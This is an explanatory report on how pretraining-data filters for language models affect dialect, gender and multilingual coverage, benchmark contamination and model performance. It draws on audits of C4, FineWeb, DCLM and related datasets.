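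FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu are the most useful pair to compare because they differ only in the use of the educational classifier. The share of flagged pages is about 30 times lower in FineWeb-Edu. FineWeb-Edu contains around 9% of FineWeb's text, and if the classifier keeps the same share of pages, it keeps only about 0.3% of the flagged ones. This effect is far larger than that of the word list on C4, and it comes from a quality classifier. However, the rating prompt behind the classifier favours school material, so the classifier would also reject song lyrics and celebrity gossip in any dialect.

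Datasets also differ for reasons other than quality classifiers. FineWeb and RefinedWeb both rely on rules, yet the detector flagged four times as large a share of RefinedWeb as of FineWeb.

Deas and colleagues call AAL underrepresented because about 10% of Americans speak it but it makes up less than 0.2% of every dataset they examined. The gap is hard to interpret because many AAL speakers write in WME at work or on public websites, and much of the English on the web comes from outside the United States. Even an unfiltered copy of the whole web would therefore be less than 10% AAL.

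### How many flagged pages are really in AAL?

To check the detector, three native AAL speakers with training in linguistics or computational linguistics read 1,054 of the flagged texts from C4. For each one, they judged whether any part of it had identifiable features of AAL. Multiplying the share that did by the number of flagged pages gives an estimate of how many pages contain AAL:

| Detector's probability of AAL | Flagged pages in C4 | Share with AAL features | Implied AAL pages |
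|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% | 18,700 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% | 4,700 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% | 1,600 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 30.9% | 280 |
| 0.9 and above | 120 | 23.0% | 30 |
| Total | 60,204 | 42% | 25,300 |

The detector was wrong more often than right, and it was least accurate when it was most confident. Deas and colleagues suggest that single words mislead it. For example, it gave a list of rappers' names a 0.80 probability of being AAL, and it gave the same score to a computer file full of hash signs. The annotators found that some other mistakes were passages in other dialects, such as Hawaiian Creole, which shares spellings such as "da" with online AAL.

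The table covers only 60,204 of the 280,604 pages flagged in C4. On the other 220,400, AAL was the most likely category but had a probability below 0.5, and the annotators checked none of them. If 42% of these unchecked pages also contain AAL, C4 has about 118,000 AAL pages, or 0.03% of the dataset. If none of them do, the share is 0.007%, and if all of them do, it is 0.067%.

The detector may also have missed some AAL, such as dialogue in a novel otherwise written in WME, so the true total could be higher. Nobody knows how much it missed, because the annotators read only flagged pages. The published shares are therefore neither upper nor lower limits, although no plausible correction would bring them close to 10%.

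The detector probably makes a different proportion of mistakes in each dataset, so comparisons between datasets may not hold. A strict filter also removes lists of names and fragments of code, so some of the drop from FineWeb to FineWeb-Edu must be the loss of pages that never contained AAL. One flagged page in FineWeb-Edu describes a herbal remedy for stomach trouble, in spelling that imitates the speaker's pronunciation. An educational classifier can evidently accept dialect when the content is instructive, but a single page doesn't show how often that happens.

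The detector's mistakes also affect the 42% removal rate for C4's word list. Deas and colleagues have some further evidence about that filter from a tool that looks for 17 grammatical constructions, all of which were rarer after the list had run. Omitted "is" was the construction the tool found most often before filtering, and it was far less prominent afterwards. The list therefore changed which kinds of AAL were left, as well as how much.

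### Sixteen filters on the same pages

Finished datasets differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of one filter, so Deas and colleagues also ran 16 filters on the same text. They took 235,490 pages from RedPajama-v2 that the detector rated at least 80% likely to be AAL, and the same number that it rated at least 80% likely to be White-aligned English. They converted each filter's scores to a common scale, where a higher score means the filter is more likely to keep the page, and compared the two groups' averages.

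Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the AAL pages a lower average score. However, the 16 include one language identifier and two toxicity classifiers, and the paper lists the language and toxicity filters among the 13. The count for quality filters alone therefore appears to be 10 out of 13.

The language identifier matters because a page it rejects never gets a quality score. Blodgett and colleagues found that identifiers did worse on AAL-like tweets than on white-aligned ones. In a follow-up, *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017), Blodgett and O'Connor read hundreds of tweets from both groups and found that nearly all were in English.

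The averages don't show how many pages a developer would lose, since a strict cut-off can magnify a small gap. The paper's chart marks nine of the 16 differences as statistically significant. With so many pages in each group, the other seven must be very small.

Length could also affect the scores. The AAL pages were about a third shorter than the WME pages, and some classifiers score short pages lower regardless of dialect.

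### The Wikipedia exceptions

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, gives the usual explanation of why filters remove dialect. It argues that when Wikipedia is the standard, filtering mostly keeps third-person Standard American English in a neutral, semi-formal register. A classifier that uses Wikipedia as its reference corpus should then be among those that remove the most AAL.

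Two of the three filters that did not score African American Language (AAL) lower were trained using Wikipedia. One distinguishes Wikipedia articles from pages in RefinedWeb, and the other is the classifier used for the first version of RedPajama. If encyclopedic standards were enough to exclude dialect, these two filters should have scored AAL lower.

The result might still reflect music content more than dialect. In C4, the annotators found AAL features in only 23% to 31% of the pages that the detector rated 80% or higher, the same cut-off that Deas and colleagues used to pick pages for the filter test. RedPajama-v2 has had less filtering than C4, so the proportion there could be different. But if it's similar, most of the "AAL" pages contained no AAL, and many were probably track listings or lists of artists. Wikipedia has many pages about albums and performers, and in the *AboutMe* audit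 a classifier trained on Wikipedia gave high scores to music sites. High scores for music pages could raise the AAL group's average even if the classifier scored actual AAL poorly.

The same problem affects the other 13 filters. Most quality filters would give a low score to a bare list of song titles, so the test can't distinguish a penalty for dialect from a penalty for lists. To do that, researchers would need to compare pages that AAL speakers had checked with matched WME pages of the same kind.

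The first version of RedPajama is another reason not to assume that the exceptions readily accept AAL. One of the two Wikipedia-based filters comes from its pipeline, and the dataset has the second-lowest share of AAL-like pages of any in the study, though other steps in the pipeline may have removed such pages.

### Speech, tweets and lyrics

In a second experiment, Deas and colleagues used texts from known sources, which avoids some of the detector's problems. They scored 11,787 passages of transcribed conversation from CORAAL, a collection of recordings of AAL speakers, along with 10,000 hip hop songs and 50,000 tweets from Blodgett's collection.

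Eleven of the 16 filters were more likely to keep the conversations than the tweets or the songs, and 12 were more likely to keep tweets than songs. The conversations contain natural AAL but few of the spellings and slang found in lyrics and on social media. This suggests that the filters respond more strongly to vocabulary, spelling and genre than to AAL grammar. A word-based classifier would behave this way, because it gives "he" and "at home" the same weights whether or not "is" comes between them.

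The experiment has no matching WME conversations, tweets or songs, so it can't show whether a filter would treat the same statement differently in AAL and in WME.

Few transcripts like CORAAL's exist on the open web. Deas and colleagues conclude that the choice of sources may affect the amount of AAL in training data more than the choice of filter does. If a developer turned off every filter, the added AAL would be mostly lyrics, forum posts and tweets copied onto other sites, with very little everyday conversation.

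### What the remaining AAL looks like

Much of the AAL that does reach the datasets poorly represents how its speakers talk. Of the C4 texts in which they found AAL features, the annotators judged that 51% were probably not written by a native speaker. Of these, 70% didn't seem to be written by a human. The rest included forum posts that exaggerated AAL and companies' social media posts that imitated it, such as one that used the phrase "Ball out by clicking the link below".

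Hip hop lyrics are another large source. About 12% of the AAL-like documents in C4 share a sequence of eight tokens with a published lyric, as do nearly 15% in the version without the word list. Some of these matches will be coincidences, because eight tokens can be an ordinary phrase, but the matching also misses any lyric with altered spelling. Lyrics are part of Black culture, but a model that learns AAL mainly from them will learn a narrow version of it.

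The annotators also rated whether each AAL text was appropriate for a language model to produce and whether it reinforced stereotypes:

| Judgement of texts with AAL features | C4 | Without the word list |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate for a model to generate | 28.9% | 48.1% |
| Reinforces a stereotype | 24.5% | 40.7% |

By this measure, the word list did some of what its users wanted, since the text it removed was more often offensive or demeaning, but it also removed a disproportionate amount of AAL. These percentages are shaky because the three annotators showed little agreement. Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance, was 0.19 for appropriateness and −0.02 for stereotypes. The researchers had deliberately left both terms undefined to capture personal views. The figure for stereotypes therefore reflects little more than those three people's reactions.

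Both problems complicate the remedy of keeping more AAL. Deas and colleagues suspect that models have trouble with AAL speakers partly because examples of AAL are scarce and distorted. They also warn that collecting more text without the speakers' consent could harm their privacy or spread more caricatures.

### Harm filters and the people they remove

Text about minorities can be in any dialect, so how filters treat it is a separate question. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and found eight broad strategies that developers use to remove harmful text, including word lists and blocked web addresses. Recent reports contain less information about these strategies than older ones. The review lists ten models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, whose reports mention no such strategy for pretraining data.

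The counts of removed names described earlier come from the same study, which tested five harm filters as well as two rebuilt quality classifiers. The researchers used samples from an August 2024 crawl, each with about 103,000 documents and some 128,000 mentions of people. The table gives the share of mentions that each filter removed, with "post-colonial" covering both people from formerly colonised countries and ethnic minorities in Western ones:

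| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harm filters** | | | | |
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective classifier | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
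| **Quality classifiers** | | | | |
| Trained on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Trained on an open copy of WebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that harm filters reduce harmful content but also make vulnerable groups, especially women, less visible. Each harm filter removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men of the same origin, except for a tie under Perspective. C4's list removed a larger share of mentions of Western people than of post-colonial people, while Hatebase did the reverse.

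Filtering changes women's overall share of mentions only slightly. Women account for 21.5% of mentions before filtering, 21.2% after C4's list, and 24.7% after the quality classifier trained on the copy of WebText. In this test, the quality classifier raised women's share by more than C4's list, a harm filter, lowered it.

The test probably understates how much text C4's list removes. Stranisci and Hardmeier counted only the sentences that contained a listed word, whereas C4's makers dropped the whole page. If a woman's biography had one sentence about sex education, the test would remove that sentence, but C4 would lose the whole biography.

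A developer would want some of these removals. For example, "pornographic actor" was the most commonly removed occupation among Western women, though it isn't among the most common in the data. Other matches look accidental. The five most frequent matches for the Hatebase list included "slave" and "married to", which are ordinary in history and biography. The classifiers also differed in what they flagged. Profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that Dolma's toxicity classifier flagged.

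The study measures mentions of people famous enough to have an entry in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. Wikidata lists more men than women and more Westerners than non-Westerners. The study doesn't cover mentions of whole groups, such as "Muslims" or "gay men".

The researchers also tested whether the quality classifiers removed the sentences that a harm filter had flagged. The classifier trained on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences and about 90% of the flagged ones. The one trained on the copy of WebText kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the flagged ones. Flagged sentences therefore made up a slightly larger share of the text after quality filtering with either classifier than before it.

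## What happens when English standards of quality are applied to other languages?

The audits of occupation, place and dialect covered English pages, but *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* notes that less than half of the web's content is in English. Developers also filter pages in languages such as French, Arabic and Hindi, often using a standard first written for English.

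Developers borrow English standards of quality mainly because text in most other languages is scarce. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (AlOtaibi, Alyahya and colleagues, 2025) reports that Arabic is the sixth most spoken language but appears on only about 0.6% of the pages in two Common Crawl releases from 2025. Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues (2025) note in *BhashaKritika* that Hindi is the third most spoken language but isn't among the 20 most common in Common Crawl. In response, they had language models write 540 billion tokens of text for Indian languages.

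Examples of good writing are scarcer still. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2026) counts the texts usable as examples in more than 100 languages. For Maltese, 99% came from the Aya Collection, a set of AI-generated instructions and responses with no guarantee of quality. The parts for Maltese, Icelandic, Khmer and about 17 other languages each contain 3,572,365 texts, so they are probably translations of a single set.

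Language models can also rate text less reliably outside English. AlOtaibi's team had a model rate 10,000 Arabic pages twice, once with FineWeb-Edu's English prompt and once with an Arabic translation of it. With the Arabic prompt, the model gave lower scores and followed the instructions less well, so the team kept the English one.

Filtering rules written for English can also reject good text in other languages. *Fanar* (2025), a paper on an Arabic-centred AI platform, shows a good Arabic article that would fail a rule requiring three paragraphs of at least 200 characters each, because only one of its paragraphs is that long. *FineWeb2* (2025), on the multilingual successor to FineWeb, compares the English settings for such rules with settings calculated from each language's own web pages or Wikipedia.

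### Three ways to score pages in another language

The most direct method is to build a reference corpus in each language. A team at EPFL did this for FineWeb2-HQ, a filtered version of FineWeb2 in 20 languages. For each language, the team collected up to 80,000 examples of high-quality text and the same number of random FineWeb2 pages, then trained a small neural network to distinguish the two groups by their embeddings. They trained each classifier separately so that one language's biases would not affect another's, and kept the top-scoring 10% of pages.

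These reference sets are less local than they sound. They include MMLU exam questions professionally translated into 14 languages, along with conversations, human-written instructions and questions from local exams. The rest comes from the Aya Collection. Turki counts about 19,600 French texts in the other sources, so about three quarters of the 80,000 French examples must come from the Aya Collection.

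Another method uses multilingual embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings, whatever the language. For example, the embedding of the English word "science" is close to that of the German "Wissenschaft". A classifier trained on embeddings of English pages can therefore score Danish ones, even if its training included no Danish.

Developers can also use machine translation. In October 2026, Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, combined it with multilingual embeddings:

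1. They took a random 0.1% of FineWeb2's text in 100 languages, about 5 million pages, and had a language model translate it into English. The prompt told the model to preserve the style, layout and even the typing errors.
2. They scored the translations with the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers, which favour school material and explanatory answers.
3. They trained a small network to predict each score from the embedding of the original, untranslated page.

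The finished classifier scores new pages without translating them. The team could have translated English pages into other languages instead, but wanted to train on text that people had put on the web in those languages. A remaining weakness is that the English classifiers score the translator's English. The translator could turn a page in a regional dialect into standard prose, and the score would then reflect the content but not the dialect.

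Using one cut-off for all languages would be risky, because the adapted classifier gave lower scores to languages it wasn't trained on. Even among six European languages in FineWeb2, *propella-1* (2026) found different distributions of quality and educational value, so a single cut-off could be too strict for some and too lenient for others. Sabolčec's team avoided this problem by keeping the top 10% within each language.

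### Equal benchmark scores

Sabolčec and colleagues trained models of three sizes on text chosen in different ways and averaged their results over nine tests, several of them in many languages:

| How the team chose the text | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 38.5 | 44.0 | 52.9 |
| FineWeb2-HQ's method | 40.9 | 45.0 | 53.0 |
| One classifier for all languages, from Turki and colleagues | 41.2 | 45.1 | 53.4 |
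| FineWeb-Edu's classifier, adapted | 41.4 | 45.0 | 53.2 |
| DCLM's classifier, adapted | 40.9 | 45.3 | 53.4 |

The adapted English classifiers did about as well as those trained on examples in each language. The differences in the last column are small partly because the largest model had already trained on 9.5 trillion tokens, and the newly filtered text added 63 billion, less than 1%.

### The tests for English bias

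Sabolčec and colleagues conclude that their classifiers match native ones "without introducing English-centric biases". They base this on two tests. INCLUDE consists of questions from academic and professional exams in many countries, and CulturalBench asks about customs and everyday culture. The team compared Turki's classifier, the strongest native one, with the adapted FineWeb-Edu classifier and a version of it trained only on English pages:

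| Test | Native | Adapted | Adapted, English pages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| INCLUDE, average of four languages | 35.3 | 36.0 | 35.3 |
| CulturalBench, easier version | 61.4 | 61.6 | 59.3 |

The INCLUDE result is more informative because the team trained new models on filtered text alone. Turki's classifier had also been trained on INCLUDE questions as examples of quality, which should have helped it, but the adapted classifier did equally well.

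But the four languages were Chinese, Japanese, French and Portuguese, all of which have plenty of web text. The CulturalBench results come from the large model whose earlier training had supplied most of its knowledge. Results for single countries are also very uncertain. The French scores of 64% and 57% correspond to 9 and 8 correct answers out of 14, or multiples of these, so they might differ by only one question.

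The conclusion is also limited to whether adapting a classifier adds bias. The team say it doesn't, "provided the base English classifier and embedding models are unbiased". They describe FineWeb-Edu's prompt as culture-neutral, but it rewards whatever the rating model considers relevant to school curricula. The native classifier learned partly from translated exam questions and AI-generated text, so it and the adapted classifier could share a bias that comparing them would not reveal.

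For languages with less data, the team tested whether the classifier scored encyclopedia articles above ordinary web pages. A language model wrote the articles for every language from the same English list of titles, which included Minecraft, the Colosseum and Elvis Presley. The classifier scored the articles higher, even in Basque, which is unrelated to any other known language. For still rarer languages, its scores nearly always correlated positively with the scores language models gave using FineWeb-Edu's prompt. *Judging Quality Across Languages* ran a similar check on Arabic, Thai and Chinese, using translations of documents that already had ratings. These tests show that an English standard can carry over to other languages, but not that the standard suits what people write in them.

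### Choosing French text with a Nordic classifier

Using one standard across languages only makes sense if the signs of quality are similar in each. In April 2026, Turki and colleagues tested this by training classifiers on groups of related languages and using them to filter French pages. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 103 billion tokens from each selection. The table also shows how closely each classifier's ranking of French pages matched that of a classifier trained on French.

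| Languages of the classifier's examples | Rank correlation with the French classifier | Average test score |
|---|---|---|
| No classifier | – | 39.5 |
| French | 1 | 40.9 |
| Other Romance languages | 0.71 | 40.6 |
| Nordic languages | 0.88 | 41.5 |

A classifier trained on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic did at least as well as the French one, and better than one trained on Spanish, Italian and other Romance languages closely related to French. The team suggests that the Romance classifier had learned grammatical patterns that don't quite fit French. But it also used a wider set of examples. With the same wider set, even a Romance classifier that included French had a correlation of only 0.78, so leaving out French explains only part of the drop.

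Most of these figures come from single training runs. Drawing a different random sample of examples for the French classifier changed the average by 0.8 points, more than the Nordic classifier's lead of 0.6. For Spanish, a classifier trained on all languages scored 38.6 and a Spanish-only one scored 37.5, but another Spanish-only classifier with a different sample scored 38.4. There is good evidence that quality scores transfer between languages, but only weak evidence that borrowing from other languages works better than using a native classifier.

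Turki and colleagues hypothesised that quality is a measurable density of information and logical coherence. But they caution that the classifiers may have learned Wikipedia's formatting or the templates of instruction datasets, which look alike in every language.

The classifier for all languages moved a French essay on poetry from about 18.8 millionth place to 10,298th. Formatting may well be the reason, since the essay has the headings "Introduction", "Thesis", "Antithesis" and "Conclusion". But the same classifier demoted a passage of fluent nonsense, about a person who "has a bottle of life", that the French classifier had ranked near the top. This suggests some sensitivity to meaning, although the effect was much weaker in Spanish and absent in Chinese.

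Genre also affected the rankings. The classifier trained on other Romance languages moved a psalm from near the bottom into the top 83,000 pages, and moved a news report about a French sprinter reaching a semi-final down 304 million places. The team reads this as a preference for encyclopedic text over ordinary reporting, but it picked these pages from the largest changes in rank, so they don't show how common such shifts are.

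### Local news as an example of low quality

Turki's team also tried replacing the random pages they used as examples of low quality with harder ones, which an earlier classifier had scored above the middle but below the top quarter. One is a French school's page about its enrolment figures and newspaper collection, which they describe as flawlessly written but "hyper-local". With these examples, the average score for French rose from 40.9 to 41.7. The same method could teach a classifier to reject a well-written report about a town's postponed bridge vote.

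There is some evidence that strict filtering loses regional knowledge. When the team kept the top 15% of pages instead of the top 10%, scores on INCLUDE rose in all three languages they tried:

| Language | Top 10% | Top 15% |
|---|---|---|
| French | 42.2 | 47.3 |
| Spanish | 38.9 | 40.4 |
| Chinese | 35.4 | 37.8 |

With only about 400 to 550 questions per language, no single increase is conclusive. Filtering still helped overall, since the French model trained without a classifier scored 38.7.

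*Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It grades documents on a scale from highly local, such as regional news and council notices, to completely universal, such as mathematics. About 72% of the completely universal documents are reference or educational material, while local ones cover a wider range of genres. Models trained only on universal text had narrower knowledge, as measured by tests that include law, social science and regional history.

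### Arabic classifiers that rejected good pages

Native examples don't guarantee a good classifier either. AlOtaibi and colleagues trained three fastText classifiers on Arabic text and tested them on 100 pages that people had labelled as high or low quality. Half the pages used Common Crawl's ready-made plain text, and half used text that the team had extracted more cleanly from the HTML. The published accuracy and F1 scores imply these counts:

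| Classifier | Examples of quality | Contrasting examples | Good pages found in plain text | Good pages found in clean text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wikipedia | Filtered plain text | 0 of 3 | 2 of 23 |
| B | Wikipedia and two other Arabic collections | Unfiltered plain text | 0 of 3 | 9 of 23 |
| C | Wikipedia and FineWeb2 | Unfiltered text from HTML | 3 of 3 | 22 of 23 |

Classifier A was 94% accurate on the plain text because it rejected all 50 pages, 47 of which were poor. Its contrasting examples were the same kind of text as those pages, so it had probably learned to reject the source. Classifier C accepted all three good pages, but also 22 of the 47 poor ones.

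The plain text had only three good pages, so a score of zero on it means little. Classifier A's failure on the clean text is harder to dismiss. But the test counted yes-or-no answers, and the same classifiers might have given better results if a developer had ranked the pages and kept the top tenth.

Arabic also shows the risk of copying a retention rate. FineWeb2-HQ kept 56% of Arabic pages in its experiments, to have enough text, but only 10% in the released dataset. When Turki's team later kept 10% using the same type of classifier, the model averaged 36.6, compared with 37.1 without a classifier. The lower score may have come from repetition, because the team had to repeat the smaller selection ten times to train for as long.

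### Which pages disappear within a language

These studies judge filters mainly by the test scores of models trained on the filtered data. Apart from a few example pages, they don't report which regions, dialects or genres each filter removed. The FineWeb2-HQ team considers fairness beyond the scope of its work, and released the data partly so that others could look for biases.

Researchers could use the country labels from Al Ghussin and colleagues to compare how many French pages from Senegal and from France pass a filter. Dialects would be harder to audit because language identifiers may discard or mislabel the pages, as they do with some English pages from Asia. Dialects also have little human-written text to train on. For Levantine Arabic, Turki's team had 81 human-written examples and about 3.6 million from the Aya Collection.

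## Do the filters' preferences change what trained models can do?

Quality filters make models better at the tests that developers use. These tests don't measure whether filtering also makes models worse at understanding people whose writing the filters remove, so that is much harder to establish.

### The gains on standard tests

The main argument for filtering is that a model learns more from the same amount of computation. In the FineWeb-Edu project, a model trained on about 38 billion filtered tokens matched one trained on 350 billion tokens that hadn't been through the educational filter. Li and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, and compared them with Meta's Llama 3, which has 8 billion:

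| Training data | Tokens | Average over 22 tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.14 trillion | 38.7 | 26.3 |
| DCLM | 0.14 trillion | 44.1 | 38.3 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.28 trillion | 41.9 | 37.3 |
| DCLM | 0.28 trillion | 48.9 | 50.8 |
| DCLM, with added code and mathematics | 2.6 trillion | 57.1 | 63.7 |
| Llama 3 (Meta's own data) | 15 trillion | 57.6 | 66.2 |

The longest DCLM run came close to Llama 3 with less than a sixth of the computation. But Meta filters its data too, so this doesn't show how much of the gain comes from filtering.

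Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, come closer to isolating the classifier's effect. They trained models with 7 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens, using DCLM and the version of RefinedWeb that DCLM's classifier had selected from. The model trained on DCLM alone averaged 44.4 on the 22 tasks, compared with 41.3 for one trained on 90% RefinedWeb and 10% DCLM. On MMLU, an academic exam, they scored 42.2 and 25.7, the second barely better than guessing. So the classifier raised the 22-task average by about 3 points and the MMLU score by more than 16.

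### Tests that resemble the favoured text

The 22 tasks include two sets of school science questions, trivia from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, law school admission puzzles and several reading comprehension tests. In others, the model must complete a sentence or work out what a pronoun refers to.

Many of these tests, and MMLU, look a lot like the answered questions that DCLM's classifier favours and the textbook material that FineWeb-Edu's classifier favours. Li's team acknowledge that their tests don't cover fairness, safety or a range of languages. A filter could therefore remove most text written in a dialect without affecting the test results.

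In *GAPERON* (2025), Godey, Antoun and colleagues tested how strongly classifiers prefer exam material. They hid 35 test questions, each a separate document that included the solution, among 99,965 pages from FineWeb. Fifteen questions came from MMLU, ten from GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and ten from GPQA (very difficult science questions). They then ranked all 100,000 documents with four classifiers.

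DCLM's classifier placed every MMLU and GSM8K question in the top 5%. FineWeb-Edu's also ranked them high, though less consistently. The team's own classifier, which imitates a language model's ratings for accuracy, clarity, grammar and general usefulness, gave them no significant advantage. The fourth was an older textbook classifier from the first OLMo project. In general, classifiers known for producing better test results also ranked the test questions higher.

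This matters because test questions often leak onto the web, and a filter can unintentionally make them more common in the training data. The 35 questions made up 0.035% of the collection. If a developer kept only the top 10% of documents and all 35 questions were among them, their share would rise tenfold, to 0.35%. With the top 5%, it would rise twentyfold, to 0.7%.

The sample of questions is small, and a question followed by its solution is the format that DCLM's classifier learned to favour. A leaked question in the middle of a long forum page might rank much lower.

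### How much of the gain could leaked questions explain?

Exact copies of test questions probably explain little of the gain. Godey's team searched the training data of two generations of OLMo models for MMLU questions. They found 24% of the questions in the data for OLMo 2, which includes DCLM, and 1% in the data for OLMo 1. OLMo 2's 7-billion-parameter model scored 6.2 points higher on the questions found in its training data than on the rest. Even if leaks caused the whole difference, they would have added only about 1.5 points (0.24 × 6.2) to its MMLU score.

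The true figure could be lower, because other models also did better on the same questions. The gap was 5.4 points for Mistral 7B and 3.9 for Llama 2 7B, both released before DCLM. Those models may have seen the questions elsewhere, or the questions may be easier. The true figure could also be higher, because the search missed copies with different formatting.

Li and colleagues tested for leaked test questions more directly. They searched DCLM for pages that contained the end of an MMLU question and one of its answer options, deleted the matching text and trained a new model. It scored 52.7 on MMLU, compared with 51.8 for the original, so deleting the matches did not lower the score.

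Text that merely resembles the tests is harder to rule out as an explanation. Li's team deleted only the matching questions and options, which would have left explanations and similar questions in place. Godey and colleagues found that practice on some tests can help with others. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a mixture containing 16% test questions, then gave it four tests that weren't in the mixture:

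| Test | Before training on test questions | After |
|---|---|---|
| CareQA (medical exam questions) | 39.4 | 56.3 |
| PROST (physical reasoning) | 32.8 | 34.3 |
| StoryCloze (choosing a story's ending) | 74.0 | 74.7 |
| ANLI (whether one statement follows from another) | 40.5 | 39.8 |

The score rose by 17 points on the medical exam and hardly changed on the other tests. Some of that increase may reflect real medical knowledge, since several exams cover the same facts. The mixture had a far higher proportion of test questions than any filtered web dataset, so the experiment shows that exam practice can carry over to other exams, but not how much it contributes to DCLM's results.

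DCLM contains many near-copies of the same pages, and Fang's team found that the pages with the most copies were especially useful. When they removed all the near-copies before drawing a sample, the model's MMLU score fell from 42.2 to 28.5. When they kept only pages with at least seven near-copies, and one copy of each, the score was 40.0, even though this discarded over 96% of the documents. They take this as evidence that widely copied pages are of higher quality. Quizzes and exam explanations may also be among the most widely copied pages, but the team didn't examine this.

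A filter with other preferences might improve other abilities. Godey's team chose web pages for their writing and general usefulness instead of their educational value. When a language model judged story continuations, the team's models generally got higher ratings than comparable models in both English and French, but they did worse on benchmarks such as MMLU and HellaSwag. The filter may not fully explain the lower benchmark scores, since the team lists several other choices that could have hurt performance. In small trial runs, models trained on the top 10% of pages under the team's classifier had done about as well on benchmarks as models trained on FineWeb-Edu.

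### Traits that pass from the data to the model

A dataset also leaves recognisable traces in a model's writing. In *Measuring Bias of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Bias Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) trained a small neural network to tell whether a text came from the DCLM, RefinedWeb or FineWeb-Edu dataset. It was right for 89.8% of unseen texts, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

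They then had three published models, each trained on one of those datasets, generate 8,192 texts apiece from a single starting token. The same network, which had not been trained on any model's output, matched 89.2% of these texts to the right dataset. The models differ in size and length of training, but those differences alone wouldn't make a model's output resemble its own training dataset.

The traces are not all effects of quality filtering. The program that extracted DCLM's text from web pages often puts blank lines between sentences, which makes its pages easy to spot. To see how much formatting matters, Mansour and Heckel trained networks to distinguish C4 from FineWeb, neither of which used a quality classifier. Guessing would give 50%:

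| Version of the texts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 87.4% |
| Line breaks, lists and similar formatting removed | 72.4% |
| Rewritten by a language model with little formatting | 66.0% |
| Word counts only | 63.5% |

Formatting therefore accounts for much of the difference between these two datasets, but wording and content matter too. FineWeb-Edu's large share of science and educational text is an obvious distinguishing feature, and it does come from the classifier.

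Models also reproduce the proportions of their training data. Mansour and Heckel examined two models trained on known mixtures of sources, such as books, computer code and Wikipedia. Each source's share of the models' unprompted output roughly matched its share of the training data, though the network used to identify the sources often confused the two web sources.

A model trained on less of a dialect will therefore probably produce less of it by default. But people usually want a model to understand their questions, and a model that rarely writes AAL might still understand it well.

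### When strict filtering stops paying

A strict filter leaves less text, and the largest models need a lot of it. Developers can either loosen the filter or train on the same pages several times. Fang and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) compared the two options using the same total number of training tokens. They found that ten passes over DCLM gave better results than one pass over RefinedWeb, which is about ten times larger.

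This worked only when they adjusted weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's internal numbers small and so discourages it from memorising pages. The table gives the average over the 22 tasks for models with 12.6 billion parameters, trained on 252 billion tokens from DCLM:

| Passes over the data | Usual weight decay | Doubled weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 54.7 |
| 2 | 54.1 | 54.6 |
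| 5 | 53.2 | 53.9 |
| 10 | 48.9 | 52.3 |

With the usual weight decay, training for ten passes over the same text lowered the score by 6 points compared with training on fresh text. With doubled weight decay, the score was less than 3 points below the best result.

However, repetition hurt more when the model was large relative to the amount of text, and with too few distinct pages, repeated DCLM data did worse than a single pass over RefinedWeb. Fang's team expect a few passes over RefinedWeb to beat many passes over DCLM when computation is plentiful and text is scarce.

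In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took this to the extreme by giving models as much training as they could use. They drew 670 million tokens at random from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions. A filter for English kept 28% of the text, RefinedWeb's rules kept 13%, and the full DCLM pipeline kept 2%. They trained models of several sizes on each version for many passes and measured how well the models predicted other text.

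With little computation, the unfiltered data gave the worst results. But for models with at least 330 million parameters, it eventually beat all five filtered versions. For the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, it never overtook most of them. The unfiltered data gave better results even when models were tested on text from FineWeb-Edu, so rejected pages can help a model predict the kind of text that the filter prefers. The larger models even benefited from extra pages whose words the researchers had shuffled.

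This doesn't mean that developers should drop their filters now. DCLM's version of the small sample contained only about 14 million tokens, roughly as much as a hundred novels, so the models had to train on it thousands of times. With larger samples, it took more training for the unfiltered data to give better results than the filtered data. A billion-parameter model needed only one pass through the unfiltered 670-million-token sample to do better than with RefinedWeb's rules, but about ten passes through a 10-billion-token sample.

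From this trend, Mohri and colleagues estimate that using all 240 trillion tokens of their crawl data without a filter would become worthwhile once training uses about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times their figure for the largest current training runs. The estimate is very uncertain because the full crawl is 24,000 times larger than their largest sample. It also compares raw text with text filtered by RefinedWeb's rules, not by a quality classifier, so developers can't use it to decide when to stop using classifiers.

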